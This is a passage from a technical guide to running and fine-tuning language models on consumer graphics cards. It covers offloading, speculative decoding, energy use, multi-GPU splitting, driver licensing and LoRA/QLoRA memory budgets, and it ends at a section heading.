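The share is 6% for one request, 40% for eight and 98% for 64. Knoop and Holtmann's results fit this pattern. In short chats on an RTX 5090, gpt-oss-20b was 23% faster than Qwen3-8B with 32 requests but only 4% faster with 64. On the 5060 Ti, gpt-oss-20b generated 488 tokens per second and Qwen3-8B generated 1,249, probably because gpt-oss-20b's weights left little room for the cache.

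### What happens when a model spills into system memory

If a model is slightly too large, llama.cpp can leave some layers in system memory and let the computer's main processor calculate them. The two parts take turns, so their times add up:

time per token = (bytes on the card ÷ card bandwidth) + (bytes in system memory ÷ system bandwidth)

Qwen3.8-27B at 4.9 bits has 16.5 GB of weights, which don't all fit on a 16 GB RTX 5070 Ti. The cache and working space need about 1.5 GB, which leaves 14.5 GB for weights, so the other 2 GB must go into system memory. A typical desktop with two sticks of DDR5 memory reads about 90 GB/s. For each token, the card takes 16.2 milliseconds to handle its 14.5 GB, and the processor takes 22.2 milliseconds to handle the other 2 GB.

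| Weights in system memory | Time per token | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None (if the card were larger) | 18.4 ms | 54 tokens/s |
| 2 GB | 38.4 ms | 26 tokens/s |
| Half | 101 ms | 10 tokens/s |
| All | 183 ms | 5 tokens/s |

Moving an eighth of the weights off the card halves the speed. An example in the documentation for *llama-bench*, llama.cpp's benchmark tool, shows a similar drop. A 4-bit 7-billion-parameter model ran at 132 tokens per second with all 35 of its parts on the card, 72 with 34 and 61 with 33, though in that old version the last parts may have been cache rather than weights. If the lower quality is acceptable, the owner of the 5070 Ti would do better with a 3-bit file of their model, which fits on the card and has a ceiling of 66 tokens per second.

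Mixture-of-experts models slow down much less when they spill. About a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B would not fit on the same card, but each token uses only a few experts, so the processor reads about 0.4 GB per token on average, and the ceiling stays above 150 tokens per second. It helps to move only experts off the card, because every token uses the attention weights.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

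Decode for one user leaves most of a card's arithmetic capacity idle, and speculative decoding puts some of it to use. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, one after another. The main model then checks all the guesses in a single pass, which takes little longer than producing one token because it reads its weights only once. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it disagrees with and replaces that one with its own choice. The result is the same text the main model would have written alone, apart from tiny rounding differences. (When the software picks tokens at random, a slightly more complicated rule preserves the main model's probabilities.)

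If each guess has a chance a of being right and the draft model makes four guesses, each pass yields on average

tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + a³ + a⁴

Suppose an RTX 3090 runs Qwen3.8-27B at 4.9 bits, with a ceiling of 57 tokens per second. Each pass takes 17.6 milliseconds, and a draft model with 0.8 billion parameters adds about 2.1 milliseconds to guess four tokens. If 70% of the guesses are right, a pass yields 2.8 tokens and the ceiling rises to about 140 tokens per second. The ceiling is 98 if 50% are right and 72 if 30% are. Code and text that repeats parts of the prompt are easier to guess than a story.

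Multi-token prediction works the same way but replaces the draft model with a small add-on that the developer trains along with the main model. The add-on takes little memory, and its predictions tend to be better because it can use the main model's intermediate results. Qwen3.8-27B comes with one.

Both methods help a single user most. A busy server has less unused computing capacity, and checking five tokens for each of 32 requests takes as much work as a batch of 160. Mixture-of-experts models also gain less, because the tokens in a pass use different experts. By the formula above, a pass over five tokens would read 28% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, instead of the 6% read for one token.

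### How much energy does a token take?

Zähl and colleagues measured the power draw of an RTX 4060 Ti 16GB while it ran small models in Ollama for one user at a time. They gave each model the same 15 prompts three times and read the card's power twice a second. Qwen2.5-7B drew 119 watts on average and used 2.48 joules per token. The 3-billion-parameter version used 1.17 joules per token, and the 0.5-billion-parameter version used 0.27.

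Batching lowers the energy per token. Knoop and Holtmann's figures for Qwen3-8B, converted to joules, are:

| Card and work | Format | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 8K prompts, 8 requests | BF16 | 1.45 |
| | W4A16 | 1.17 |
| | NVFP4 | 0.86 |
| RTX 5070 Ti, 8K prompts, 8 requests | NVFP4 | 0.99 |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 8K prompts, 8 requests | NVFP4 | 1.07 |
| RTX 5090, 32K prompts, 4 requests | NVFP4 | 4.13 |
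| RTX 5090, short chats, 128 requests | NVFP4 | 0.05 |

The RTX 5090 draws far more power than the smaller cards but finishes sooner, so it uses slightly less energy per token. Prompt length and the number of requests affect energy per token much more than the choice of card does. These figures cover only the card, and Knoop and Holtmann estimate that the rest of the machine adds 20% to 40%.

Thinking modes raise the energy per answer, mostly because the model writes more. In Zähl and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-4B used 3,590 joules per prompt with thinking on and 879 with it off, though the energy per token was almost the same. The average wait for a complete answer rose from about 8 seconds to 29.

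A single user generating a hundred 300-token answers a day with Qwen2.5-7B on the 4060 Ti would use 7.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs about $1 at US prices. The same card draws about 20 watts while idle with the model loaded. Left on all year, it would use about 175 kilowatt-hours idling, more than twenty times as much as generating the answers.

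## What does a second or fourth card add?

A second card nearly doubles the memory available to a model, because each card stores only its share of the weights and KV cache, plus some working space of its own. Two 16 GB cards can hold Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, a model too large for either card alone. The effect on speed is less predictable, because it depends on whether the cards work at the same time and how long they spend exchanging results.

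### Splitting a model by layers

Pipeline parallelism gives each card a run of consecutive layers. With Qwen3-8B and two cards, each new token takes three steps:

1. The first card runs layers 1 to 18.
2. It sends the result to the second card. This is 4,096 numbers, or about 8 KB in BF16.
3. The second card runs layers 19 to 36 and produces the next token.

The first card can't start on the next token until the second card has finished the current one. With a single user, each card is idle half the time, so the pair generates text no faster than one card. Two or four RTX 5090s running Qwen3-8B in BF16 have the same ceiling as one, 109 tokens per second.

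Prefill is different because the software already has the whole prompt. It can cut the prompt into chunks and start the second chunk on the first card while the second card works on the first chunk. If all chunks take equally long,

speedup = chunks × cards ÷ (chunks + cards − 1)

An 8,192-token prompt split into 16 chunks would be processed 1.9 times as fast on two cards and 3.4 times as fast on four. Requests from several users can keep the cards busy in the same way.

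By default, llama.cpp splits a model across cards by layer. Its documentation recommends this method for fast prefill and for cards with a slow connection between them. The shares can be unequal, so a 24 GB card can hold three-quarters of a model and an 8 GB card the rest.

### Splitting every layer

Tensor parallelism divides each table of weights among the cards, so they all work on each layer together. This is possible because a layer's outputs are sums. With weights of 2 and 3 and inputs of 4 and 5, the output is 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23. One card can compute the 8 and the other the 15, and then they exchange their results and add them. Programmers call this step an all-reduce.

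According to *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026), the cards need one all-reduce after the attention part of each layer and another after the feed-forward part. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so it needs 72 all-reduces per token. With two cards, each card sends 8 KB per all-reduce, or 0.59 MB per token, which is 72 times as much as with layer splitting. With four cards, each card sends 0.88 MB per token using the usual all-reduce method.

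Splitting each layer across two cards halves the weights each card reads, so even a single user can get faster answers. The number of cards normally has to divide the model's attention heads evenly. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads, so two or four cards work but three don't.

NVIDIA's *How to Build a Multi-GPU AI PC* gives a gain of up to about 1.8 times from tensor parallelism in llama.cpp with two identical cards. The program's documentation still calls this mode experimental. It does not work with a quantized KV cache or with some model designs.

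### A worked example over PCIe

A full 16-lane slot carries 32 GB/s in each direction with PCIe 4.0 and 64 GB/s with PCIe 5.0, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Real transfers are somewhat slower. One user reports about 25 GB/s with PCIe 4.0 in *Low P2P GPU bandwidth performance between GeForce GPUs*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum.

In decode, the delay in starting and finishing each exchange matters more than the amount of data, since 0.59 MB takes only about 0.01 milliseconds to transfer at 64 GB/s. The table assumes a delay of 20 microseconds for each of the 72 exchanges, or 1.4 milliseconds per token, but the true figure depends on the machine and the software.

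| Cards and format | One card | Two cards: reading + exchanging | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, BF16 | 9.2 ms | 4.6 + 1.4 ms | 1.5 |
| RTX 5090, 4.5 bits | 2.6 ms | 1.3 + 1.4 ms | 0.9 |
| RTX 5060 Ti, 4.5 bits | 10.3 ms | 5.1 + 1.4 ms | 1.6 |

Quantizing the weights shortens the reading but not the exchanges. Fast cards running a small 4-bit model therefore gain the least from tensor parallelism.

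In prefill, the amount of data does matter. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, each card sends 8,192 × 0.59 MB, or 4.8 GB. The arithmetic takes at least 0.64 seconds on one RTX 5090 in BF16 and 0.32 seconds on two. If the cards don't calculate while they exchange data, the result depends heavily on the connection:

| Speed between the cards | Exchanging | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB/s | 0.08 s | 0.40 s | 1.6 |
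| 25 GB/s | 0.19 s | 0.51 s | 1.2 |
| 14 GB/s | 0.34 s | 0.66 s | 1.0 |

Splitting by layers would send only 67 MB for the same prompt, which takes about a millisecond at 64 GB/s.

### What two cards achieved in tests

Knoop and Holtmann used tensor parallelism for all their two-card tests. These are their results for Qwen3-8B in NVFP4, with the total speed in tokens per second and the average wait for the first token:

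| Work | Card | One card | Two cards | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K prompts, 8 requests | RTX 5060 Ti | 115, 9.7 s | 158, 2.6 s | 1.37 |
| | RTX 5070 Ti | 211, 5.2 s | 332, 0.9 s | 1.57 |
| | RTX 5090 | 411, 0.45 s | 530, 0.62 s | 1.29 |
| LoRA adapters, 64 requests | RTX 5060 Ti | 411, 37 s | 546, 2.5 s | 1.33 |
| | RTX 5070 Ti | 1,044, 11.6 s | 911, 7.9 s | 0.87 |
| | RTX 5090 | 1,683, 0.4 s | 1,492, 1.6 s | 0.89 |
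| Short chats, 64 requests | RTX 5060 Ti | 1,798, 0.35 s | 1,646, 0.56 s | 0.92 |
| | RTX 5070 Ti | 2,899, 0.24 s | 3,172, 0.22 s | 1.09 |
| | RTX 5090 | 4,678, 0.13 s | 4,466, 0.17 s | 0.95 |

With long prompts, the 16 GB cards probably gained as much from the extra memory as from sharing the work, since one card could not hold all eight caches. A single RTX 5090 already had enough memory. Adding a second raised the total speed by 29% but delayed the first token, perhaps because the exchanges between cards slowed prefill. Gemma 3 12B gained only 14% from a second RTX 5090.

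Knoop and Holtmann attribute the RTX 5090s' loss in the adapter test to the exchanges and to keeping the adapters synchronized between cards. The exchanges must account for part of the loss, because the short chats also slowed down and they used no adapters. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two-card adapter runs stored the KV cache in 8 bits, while most single-card runs used 16.

When the model fits on one card, it is usually better to run a separate copy on each card and divide the requests between them. One RTX 5090 produced 1,304 tokens per second with 32 adapter requests. Two cards running separate copies should produce about 2,600 with 64 requests, because they would have no data to exchange. That is 75% more than the pair produced with tensor parallelism, though Knoop and Holtmann did not test separate copies.

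### What gaming cards lack

The RTX 3090 and 3090 Ti were the last GeForce cards with an NVLink connector, which joins two cards at about 56 GB/s in each direction. NVLink may not speed up decode much on two 3090s. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) used RTX A5000s, workstation cards of the same generation, joined in NVLink pairs, and reported similar bandwidths for NVLink and PCIe at the message sizes in its inference tests. NVLink should help more with the larger transfers in training.

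NVIDIA's drivers also prevent gaming cards from sending data directly to each other over PCIe, so the data has to go through system memory. NVIDIA's engineers confirmed this for the RTX 4090 in the forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, and a reply in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs* says the same of the RTX 50 series. Some owners install modified drivers that remove the restriction.

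For inference, the benefit of direct transfers between cards looks small. *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a post on vLLM's forum, reports 14.1 GB/s between two cards with a modified driver, compared with about 1.9 GB/s previously through the processor. In nine tests with a 27B model in FP8, turning direct transfers on changed the total speed by between −1.9% and +4.7%. In an earlier coding test on the same machine, it made the model 5% to 7% slower. Each of the nine tests was run only once, and vLLM was set to reuse its work on repeated prompts, which may have hidden some of the gain in prefill. Direct transfers can also cause crashes or corrupted output on some motherboards, according to llama.cpp's documentation, so most people who only run models are better off with the standard driver.

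### Traffic in training

In data parallelism, every card holds the whole model and works on its own examples. The cards then average their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the gradients take 4 GB in BF16. With four cards, each sends 2 × ¾ × 4 GB = 6 GB per update.

Fully sharded training saves memory because each of the four cards stores only a quarter of the weights, gradients and optimizer data (running averages that help set the size of each weight change). But every card needs the full weights of each layer when it runs the model and again when it calculates the gradients. Gathering the weights twice and exchanging the gradients once transfers 3 × ¾ × 4 = 9 GB.

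The difference grows when the cards process several batches before each update. With data parallelism, each card can add up its gradients across those batches and exchange them once, while in the simplest form of full sharding the cards repeat all their communication for each batch.

| Method, four cards | Stored on each card | Sent per card, one batch | Sent per card, eight batches |
|---|---|---|---|
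| Data parallelism | whole model | 6 GB | 6 GB |
| Full sharding | a quarter | 9 GB | 72 GB |
| Pipeline | about a quarter | 0.07 GB | 0.5 GB |

The pipeline figures assume 8,192 tokens per batch and 2,048 numbers per token passed between layers. An RTX 5090 running at half its rated BF16 speed would need about 0.9 seconds to train on one batch. At 25 GB/s, full sharding adds 0.36 seconds, or nearly 40%, unless the software sends data while the card calculates. Data parallelism with eight batches per update adds only about 3%.

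Data parallelism is the better choice when the model and the data structures used to train it fit on each card. If they almost fit, sharding only the optimizer data saves a lot of memory and needs no more traffic than ordinary data parallelism. A pipeline sends very little data between cards but leaves some idle at the start and end of each update. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026), which compares training methods on eight RTX 4090s, aims for at least eight small batches to keep the cards busy.

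Because the cards can't transfer data directly to one another, *LLMQ* (2025), which describes training on four RTX 4090s, recommends sharding the weights before the gradients, the reverse of the usual order. Weights in FP8 take half as many bytes to send as gradients in BF16. Exchanging gradients also requires additions, which the cards' copying circuits can't do on their own.

Training across several machines is even harder. *Puro-2B* (2026), an account of training a small model on RTX 5090s, found that NVIDIA's software also stops a gaming card from exchanging data directly with a network adapter. The section after next covers training over the internet, where connections are far slower.

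### Several AMD or Intel cards

Two R9700s work with the standard version of vLLM when it runs directly on the computer, but running vLLM across several R9700s in a virtual machine still fails. Puget Systems reported on August 18, 2026, that two R9700s didn't work with vLLM, and *Dual R9700 local AI* (Popular AI, 2026) repeated the finding ten days later. Puget Systems retracted it on September 9 because the company had run its tests in a virtual machine.

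In the new tests, Puget Systems ran Qwen3.6-27B on two R9700s, with 500-token prompts and 200-token answers. The speeds are totals in tokens per second.

| Software | Format | One user | Eight users |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, split by layers | Q4_K_M | 23.4 | 56.0 |
| vLLM, tensor parallelism | FP8 | 15.9 | 156.2 |
| vLLM, tuned version | FP8 | 32.0 | 198.8 |
| vLLM, tuned, with multi-token prediction | FP8 | 62.8 | 320.2 |

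In FP8, each card reads about 13.5 GB per token, which limits one user to at most 47 tokens per second without multi-token prediction. On the same hardware, standard vLLM reached a third of that limit and the tuned version reached two-thirds, so an AMD owner has a lot to gain from finding the right software.

Puget Systems also reports 95.9 tokens per second for eight users with a 27B model on four Intel Arc Pro B70s. This test used 16-bit weights, so each B70 read about as much data per token as each R9700 did, and the B70 and R9700 have nearly the same memory bandwidth. The B70s were still almost 40% slower than the R9700s were with standard vLLM. Communication among four cards, slower arithmetic and less mature software may all have contributed.

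In llama.cpp, layer splitting is the safe choice for both brands, because tensor parallelism is documented to perform well only on NVIDIA cards. A mid-2026 change, *sycl : support --split-mode tensor*, added tensor parallelism for two Intel cards. It converts larger exchanges between the cards from 32 to 16 bits, which halves the traffic during prefill.

### Slots, power and heat

NVIDIA recommends at least eight PCIe 5.0 lanes for each card. The extra slots on most consumer motherboards have only one or four lanes, and adding a second solid-state drive can cut a card's slot to four without warning. Four PCIe 5.0 lanes carry at most 16 GB/s, so by the estimate above, tensor parallelism would barely speed up BF16 prefill, though splitting by layers would still work well.

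Two RTX 5090s at their full 575 watts each, about 200 watts for the rest of the machine, and the losses in the power supply add up to about 1,500 watts at the wall. That is slightly more than an ordinary US household circuit can deliver continuously. Household circuits in Europe deliver about twice as much power. Inference usually draws much less than 1,500 watts. Knoop and Holtmann measured 629 watts for two RTX 5090s with 8K prompts and 811 watts with 32K prompts. Training keeps the cards closer to their maximum draw, so an owner should lower the power limit before training.

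For two RTX 5090s, NVIDIA recommends a power supply of at least 1,600 watts, with a separate cable for each card, and warns against powering the cards from two supplies. Air-cooled RTX 5090s run hot next to each other because the upper card takes air from the lower one. A large or open case gives both cards more air.

### What the driver license allows

The restriction on data centers comes from the license for the GeForce driver, which the cards need to run NVIDIA's software. In the February 25, 2025 version, NVIDIA states that the driver "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The license does not define a data center. A machine under a desk is clearly not in one, but a rack in a commercial hosting facility probably is.

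The license also covers only cards the user owns and generally forbids using the driver for "commercial hosting services". A company's employees, or a university's students and staff, may use its machine over its secure network. It is unclear whether modified drivers are allowed, because NVIDIA permits changes to the parts it publishes as source code but prohibits bypassing technical limitations.

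Enforcement of the license seems uneven. *Puro-2B* attributes the lack of widely available RTX 5090 rentals to it, but Knoop and Holtmann rented all their cards, including RTX 5090s, through the marketplace Vast.ai.

### One large card or several cheaper ones?

Two RTX 5070 Tis have the same total memory and bandwidth as one RTX 5090, so comparing them shows how much splitting a model across two cards slows it down. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests with Qwen3-8B and 8K prompts, the pair reached 332 tokens per second and the RTX 5090 reached 411. With 32 adapter requests, the pair reached 833 and the RTX 5090 reached 1,304. The relative gap was widest with Gemma 3 27B, where the pair reached 58 and the RTX 5090 reached 112, probably because the 4-bit weights left little room for the cache on the smaller cards.

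At the prices estimated earlier, however, the two RTX 5070 Tis cost about $2,460 and the RTX 5090 costs $6,500. The table compares complete machines running Qwen3.8-27B at 4.9 bits for one user. Speeds are maximums in tokens per second, again assuming 20 microseconds per exchange, which is optimistic for four cards.

| Cards | Machine | Memory | Split by layers | Tensor parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
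| 1 × RTX 5090 | $7,400 | 32 GB | 109 (no split) | – |
| 2 × RTX 5070 Ti | $3,660 | 32 GB | 54 | 85 |
| 2 × Arc Pro B70 | $5,290 | 64 GB | 37 | 62 |
| 4 × RTX 3090, used | $7,000 | 96 GB | 57 | 143 |

For about the price of the RTX 5090 machine, four used RTX 3090s provide three times the memory and may generate text faster if tensor parallelism works well. They can also run four separate copies of a model, one per card. But they use more power, need a special motherboard, and are slower than the RTX 5090 at anything that only runs on one card. For someone whose models fit in 32 GB, the two new RTX 5070 Tis are the best value here, at half the price of the RTX 5090 machine. The RTX 5090 is worth its price mainly to someone who needs the shortest wait for long prompts or whose software can't split work between cards.

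## How large a model can a consumer card fine-tune?

A 24 GB card can run Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, but standard full training on it is limited to models of about 1.4 billion parameters. Full training adjusts every weight, and for each one the card has to store several other numbers. LoRA avoids most of this extra storage by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. QLoRA does the same with a 4-bit model, which lets the 24 GB card fine-tune the 27B model.

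### Where the memory goes

Training software usually stores five numbers for each weight:

| Item | Bytes per weight | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, in BF16 | 2 | 16.4 GB |
| Gradient, in BF16 | 2 | 16.4 GB |
| Master copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 | 32.8 GB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 32.8 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 32.8 GB |
| Total | 16 | 131.2 GB |

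*ZeRO* (2019) gives the same total of 16 bytes. The running averages belong to Adam, the most common optimizer, which is the part of the software that turns gradients into weight changes:

change = −learning rate × average gradient ÷ √(average squared gradient)

If a weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step, the division gives 1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate. If the gradient alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, its average stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

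The 32-bit master copy is needed because BF16 is too coarse to record the small weight updates in fine-tuning. Near 0.05, neighboring BF16 values are 0.00024 apart, while a typical step in full fine-tuning is about 0.00003. Rounding to BF16 would erase each of these steps, but the master copy lets them add up.

Some software leaves out the master copy and stores everything in 16 bits, which takes 8 bytes per weight. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of 58 GB on this basis for a 7-billion-parameter model, including 2 GB of activations. Red Hat (2026) charted the same proportions for a Granite model of about 2 billion parameters: 5 GB of weights, 5 GB of gradients and 10 GB of optimizer data. Published figures for full fine-tuning can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same model.

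Activations, the intermediate results of every layer, also take up memory because the software needs them to calculate the gradients. The memory they use grows with the number of tokens in the batch.

### What each saving removes

**8-bit optimizers** shrink Adam's two averages from 8 bytes per weight to 2. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) rounds the averages in blocks of 2,048 values, with unevenly spaced levels because the squared gradients vary by a factor of 1,000 or more. At each update, the software restores the averages to 32 bits for the calculation, then rounds them again. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model reached the same perplexity as with ordinary Adam, used 8.5 GB less memory and trained slightly faster. For Qwen3-8B, the memory total would fall from 131 to 82 GB.

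**Gradient checkpointing** reduces activation memory by storing only the input to each layer and recalculating the other activations when they are needed. For Qwen3-8B, the stored inputs take 36 layers × 4,096 values × 2 bytes, or 0.29 MB per token, so a batch of 4,096 tokens needs 1.2 GB. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) puts the saving at more than 80% of activation memory, with about 30% more computation.

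Checkpointing doesn't reduce the memory needed for vocabulary scores. Training requires scores for every position, not just the last, which takes another 2.5 GB for the same 4,096 tokens. Yang and Wen's software calculates the scores in small pieces and cuts the output layer's memory by more than 80%.

**GaLore** compresses the gradients before Adam uses them. Adam's averages normally take 33.6 million numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights. GaLore multiplies the gradient by a projection matrix, which reduces it to, say, 256 × 4,096. Adam's averages then take 2.1 million numbers and the projection matrix another 1 million, according to the formulas in *GaLore 2* (2025). The software expands Adam's update to full size and applies it to all the weights. It recalculates the projection every few hundred steps, so the weights can change in many different directions over a whole run.

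Zhao and colleagues combined GaLore with 8-bit averages and updated each layer as soon as its gradient was ready, so the card never held all the gradients at once. This combination cut their memory estimate by 63%, from 58 GB to about 21 GB. GaLore alone saves much less. In *ChunkFT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured almost 69 GB for GaLore with Llama 2 7B, probably because they kept 32-bit weights and gradients and used neither 8-bit averages nor layer-by-layer updates.

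ChunkFT updates one small part of the model at a time and keeps the optimizer data for the other parts in system memory. The paper that introduced it reports that it used 13.7 GB with the model in 34 parts and one example of up to 1,024 tokens. The paper's formula gives 16.7 GB, so it would be wise to leave some margin.

**Offloading** moves the optimizer's calculations to the computer's processor and its data to system memory. An early system, *ZeRO-Offload* (2021), left the card idle while the processor updated the weights. Yang and Wen's SlideFormer instead updates one layer on the processor while the card calculates gradients for the next. They report that a 16 GB RTX 4080 in a computer with 128 GB of system memory can fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B at nearly normal speed. The master copy and averages take up about 96 GB of the system memory.

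The method needs large batches to keep the card busy while the processor updates the weights. In a test with Qwen2.5-14B on an RTX 4090, the card took 170 milliseconds to compute each layer's gradients with a batch of 16 examples, while moving the gradients and updating the weights took 197 milliseconds. With 32 examples, computing the gradients took 340 milliseconds and the other steps took 220, so the card no longer had to wait.

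| Method | Bytes per weight on the card | Qwen3-8B, without activations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 | 131 GB |
| 8-bit averages | 10 | 82 GB |
| No master copy | 8 | 66 GB |
| No master copy, 8-bit averages | 6 | 49 GB |
| GaLore with both additions | about 2.7 | 22 GB |
| ChunkFT, 34 parts | about 2.5 | 20 GB |
| SlideFormer | a few layers at a time | a few GB |

### LoRA: training a small addition

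LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each table of weights, W, and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. The rank, r, is usually between 8 and 256, and α is a fixed scaling factor, often 32. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training changes B.

This is the count for one layer of Qwen3-8B at rank 16:

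| Table | Size | Frozen weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 |
| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
| Value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 |
| Three feed-forward tables | 4,096 × 12,288 each | 151.0 million | 786,432 |
| Total | | 192.9 million | 1,212,416 |

The 36 layers have 43.6 million trained weights, about 0.5% of the model. At 16 bytes each, they take 0.7 GB. The frozen weights need no gradients, averages or master copy, so the total before activations is 17.1 GB instead of 131 GB.

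LoRA also needs only slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full training, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Full training takes about six operations per weight and token, and LoRA skips the two that calculate gradients for the base model's weights, which it never changes. The finished adapter is an 87 MB file. One copy of the base model can serve many adapters, as in Knoop and Holtmann's tests.

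### QLoRA: the same with a 4-bit model

With LoRA, nearly all the remaining memory holds frozen weights. QLoRA stores them in NF4, the 4-bit format with levels spaced to fit a bell curve. Each training step works like this:

1. For each table, the software restores the scales and then the weights, which gives a temporary BF16 copy.
2. The card multiplies the activations by this copy, adds the adapter's output and discards the copy.
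3. After the last layer, the software measures the error and works backward, restoring each table again to pass the gradient to the layer before.
4. It calculates weight gradients only for the adapters, and Adam updates only those. The 4-bit weights never change.

Training on long examples can briefly need more memory than the card has. QLoRA therefore uses a paged optimizer, which lets NVIDIA's driver move Adam's averages to system memory when the card fills up and bring them back for the update. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports no slowdown from this with a 65-billion-parameter model and a batch size of 16.

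Shrinking the adapters further would save little memory. "QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" reports that for LLaMA 7B, the 4-bit model took 5,048 MB and the adapters only 26 MB. The gradients passing between layers took 567 MB for a single example without gradient checkpointing and 18 MB with it.

In 2023, QLoRA fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model in 24 hours on one 48 GB card. Fine-tuning it in 16 bits would have taken more than 780 GB of memory. GPT-4 rated the resulting chatbot at 99.3% of ChatGPT's level, give or take 4.4 points, though on only 80 prompts. Much smaller open models now do better, but hobbyists still use QLoRA.

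### The largest model for each card

Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, publishes minimum memory requirements for LoRA and QLoRA by model size. The table gives the largest listed model that fits, with its minimum memory in brackets. The LoRA entries for 12 and 16 GB are interpolated from Unsloth's figures, at about 2.7 GB per billion parameters. The full-training columns show the largest model that fits if activations take 2 GB and everything else takes 16 or 10 bytes per weight.

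| Card | QLoRA | 16-bit LoRA | Full training, standard | Full training, 8-bit averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB | 14B (8.5 GB) | about 4B | 0.6B | 1.0B |
| 16 GB | 14B (8.5 GB) | about 5B | 0.9B | 1.4B |
| 24 GB | 27B (22 GB) | 8B (22 GB) | 1.4B | 2.2B |
| 32 GB | 40B (30 GB) | 11B (29 GB) | 1.9B | 3.0B |

Offloading raises the limit for full training to 8 billion parameters on a 16 GB card and at least 14 billion on a 24 GB card, if the computer has enough system memory. At 12 bytes per weight, the 14B model needs nearly 180 GB of system memory.

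Unsloth calls its figures absolute minimums, and other measurements are often higher. *FinLoRA* (2024) reports 8.3 GB for Llama 3 8B with QLoRA and four examples at a time, where Unsloth lists 6 GB, and 30.9 GB with 16-bit LoRA, where Unsloth lists 22 GB. In their ChunkFT tests, however, Liu and colleagues measured 14.2 GB for LoRA on Llama 2 7B with one example of up to 1,024 tokens. That is less than the 19 GB Unsloth lists for that size, probably partly because Llama 2 has a small vocabulary. A 14B model will be a tight fit on a 12 GB card, so an 8B or 9B model is a safer choice.

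Mixture-of-experts models can need a lot of memory to fine-tune because the software normally gives every expert its own adapter. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that at rank 64, the adapters for Qwen3-30B-A3B have about 2.6 billion weights. At 16 bytes each, training them takes 42 GB, far more than the 4-bit model itself. Thinking Machines Lab divided the rank by the number of experts each token uses. For this model, that would reduce the experts' rank to 8 and the memory for training the adapters to a little over 5 GB.

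QLoRA is not limited to NVIDIA cards. Unsloth's software also trains on AMD and Intel cards.

### One job on a 24 GB card

Suppose the owner of an RTX 3090 wants Qwen3-8B to answer customer emails in a particular style and has 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes through the training data, the loss on new examples rose and the models got worse at following general instructions, while their answers on the task didn't improve. Two passes through the owner's examples would total 10 million tokens.

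With QLoRA at rank 16 and four examples on the card at a time, the memory adds up as follows:

| Item | Memory |
|---|---|
| Layer weights in NF4 | 3.6 GB |
| Vocabulary tables, left in BF16 | 2.5 GB |
| Adapters with gradients and optimizer data | 0.7 GB |
| Saved layer inputs | 1.2 GB |
| Vocabulary scores | 2.4 GB |
| Total before working space | 10.4 GB |

The software adds up the gradients from four groups of four examples before each update, so each batch has 16 examples and training takes 625 updates.

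LoRA needs about four operations per weight per token, and checkpointing adds two more. The job therefore takes 6 × 8.2 billion weights × 10 million tokens, or 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. NVIDIA rates the RTX 3090 at 71 trillion BF16 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the job takes 4.8 hours. If the card draws 350 watts and the rest of the machine draws 150, the job uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than 50 cents at US prices.

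The figure of 40% of rated speed is a rough guess based on a job by Dettmers and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB consumer card in under 12 hours. They made 1,875 updates with 16 examples each, and limited each example to 512 tokens. If every example was that long and the card was an RTX 4090, it ran at about 42% of its rated speed. At 40% of its rated speed, the RTX 3090 would take about 16 hours to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B on the 5,000 emails, and the job would nearly fill its memory.

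Many jobs need less data. NVIDIA suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for LoRA or QLoRA, and 1,000 of these emails would take about an hour. Choosing suitable examples matters more than collecting many. In Dettmers and colleagues' tests, about 9,000 human-written conversations produced better chatbots than 450,000 examples from academic tasks. Training on only the answers, rather than on both questions and answers, also raised average MMLU accuracy from 37.5% to 38.6%.

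### Does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

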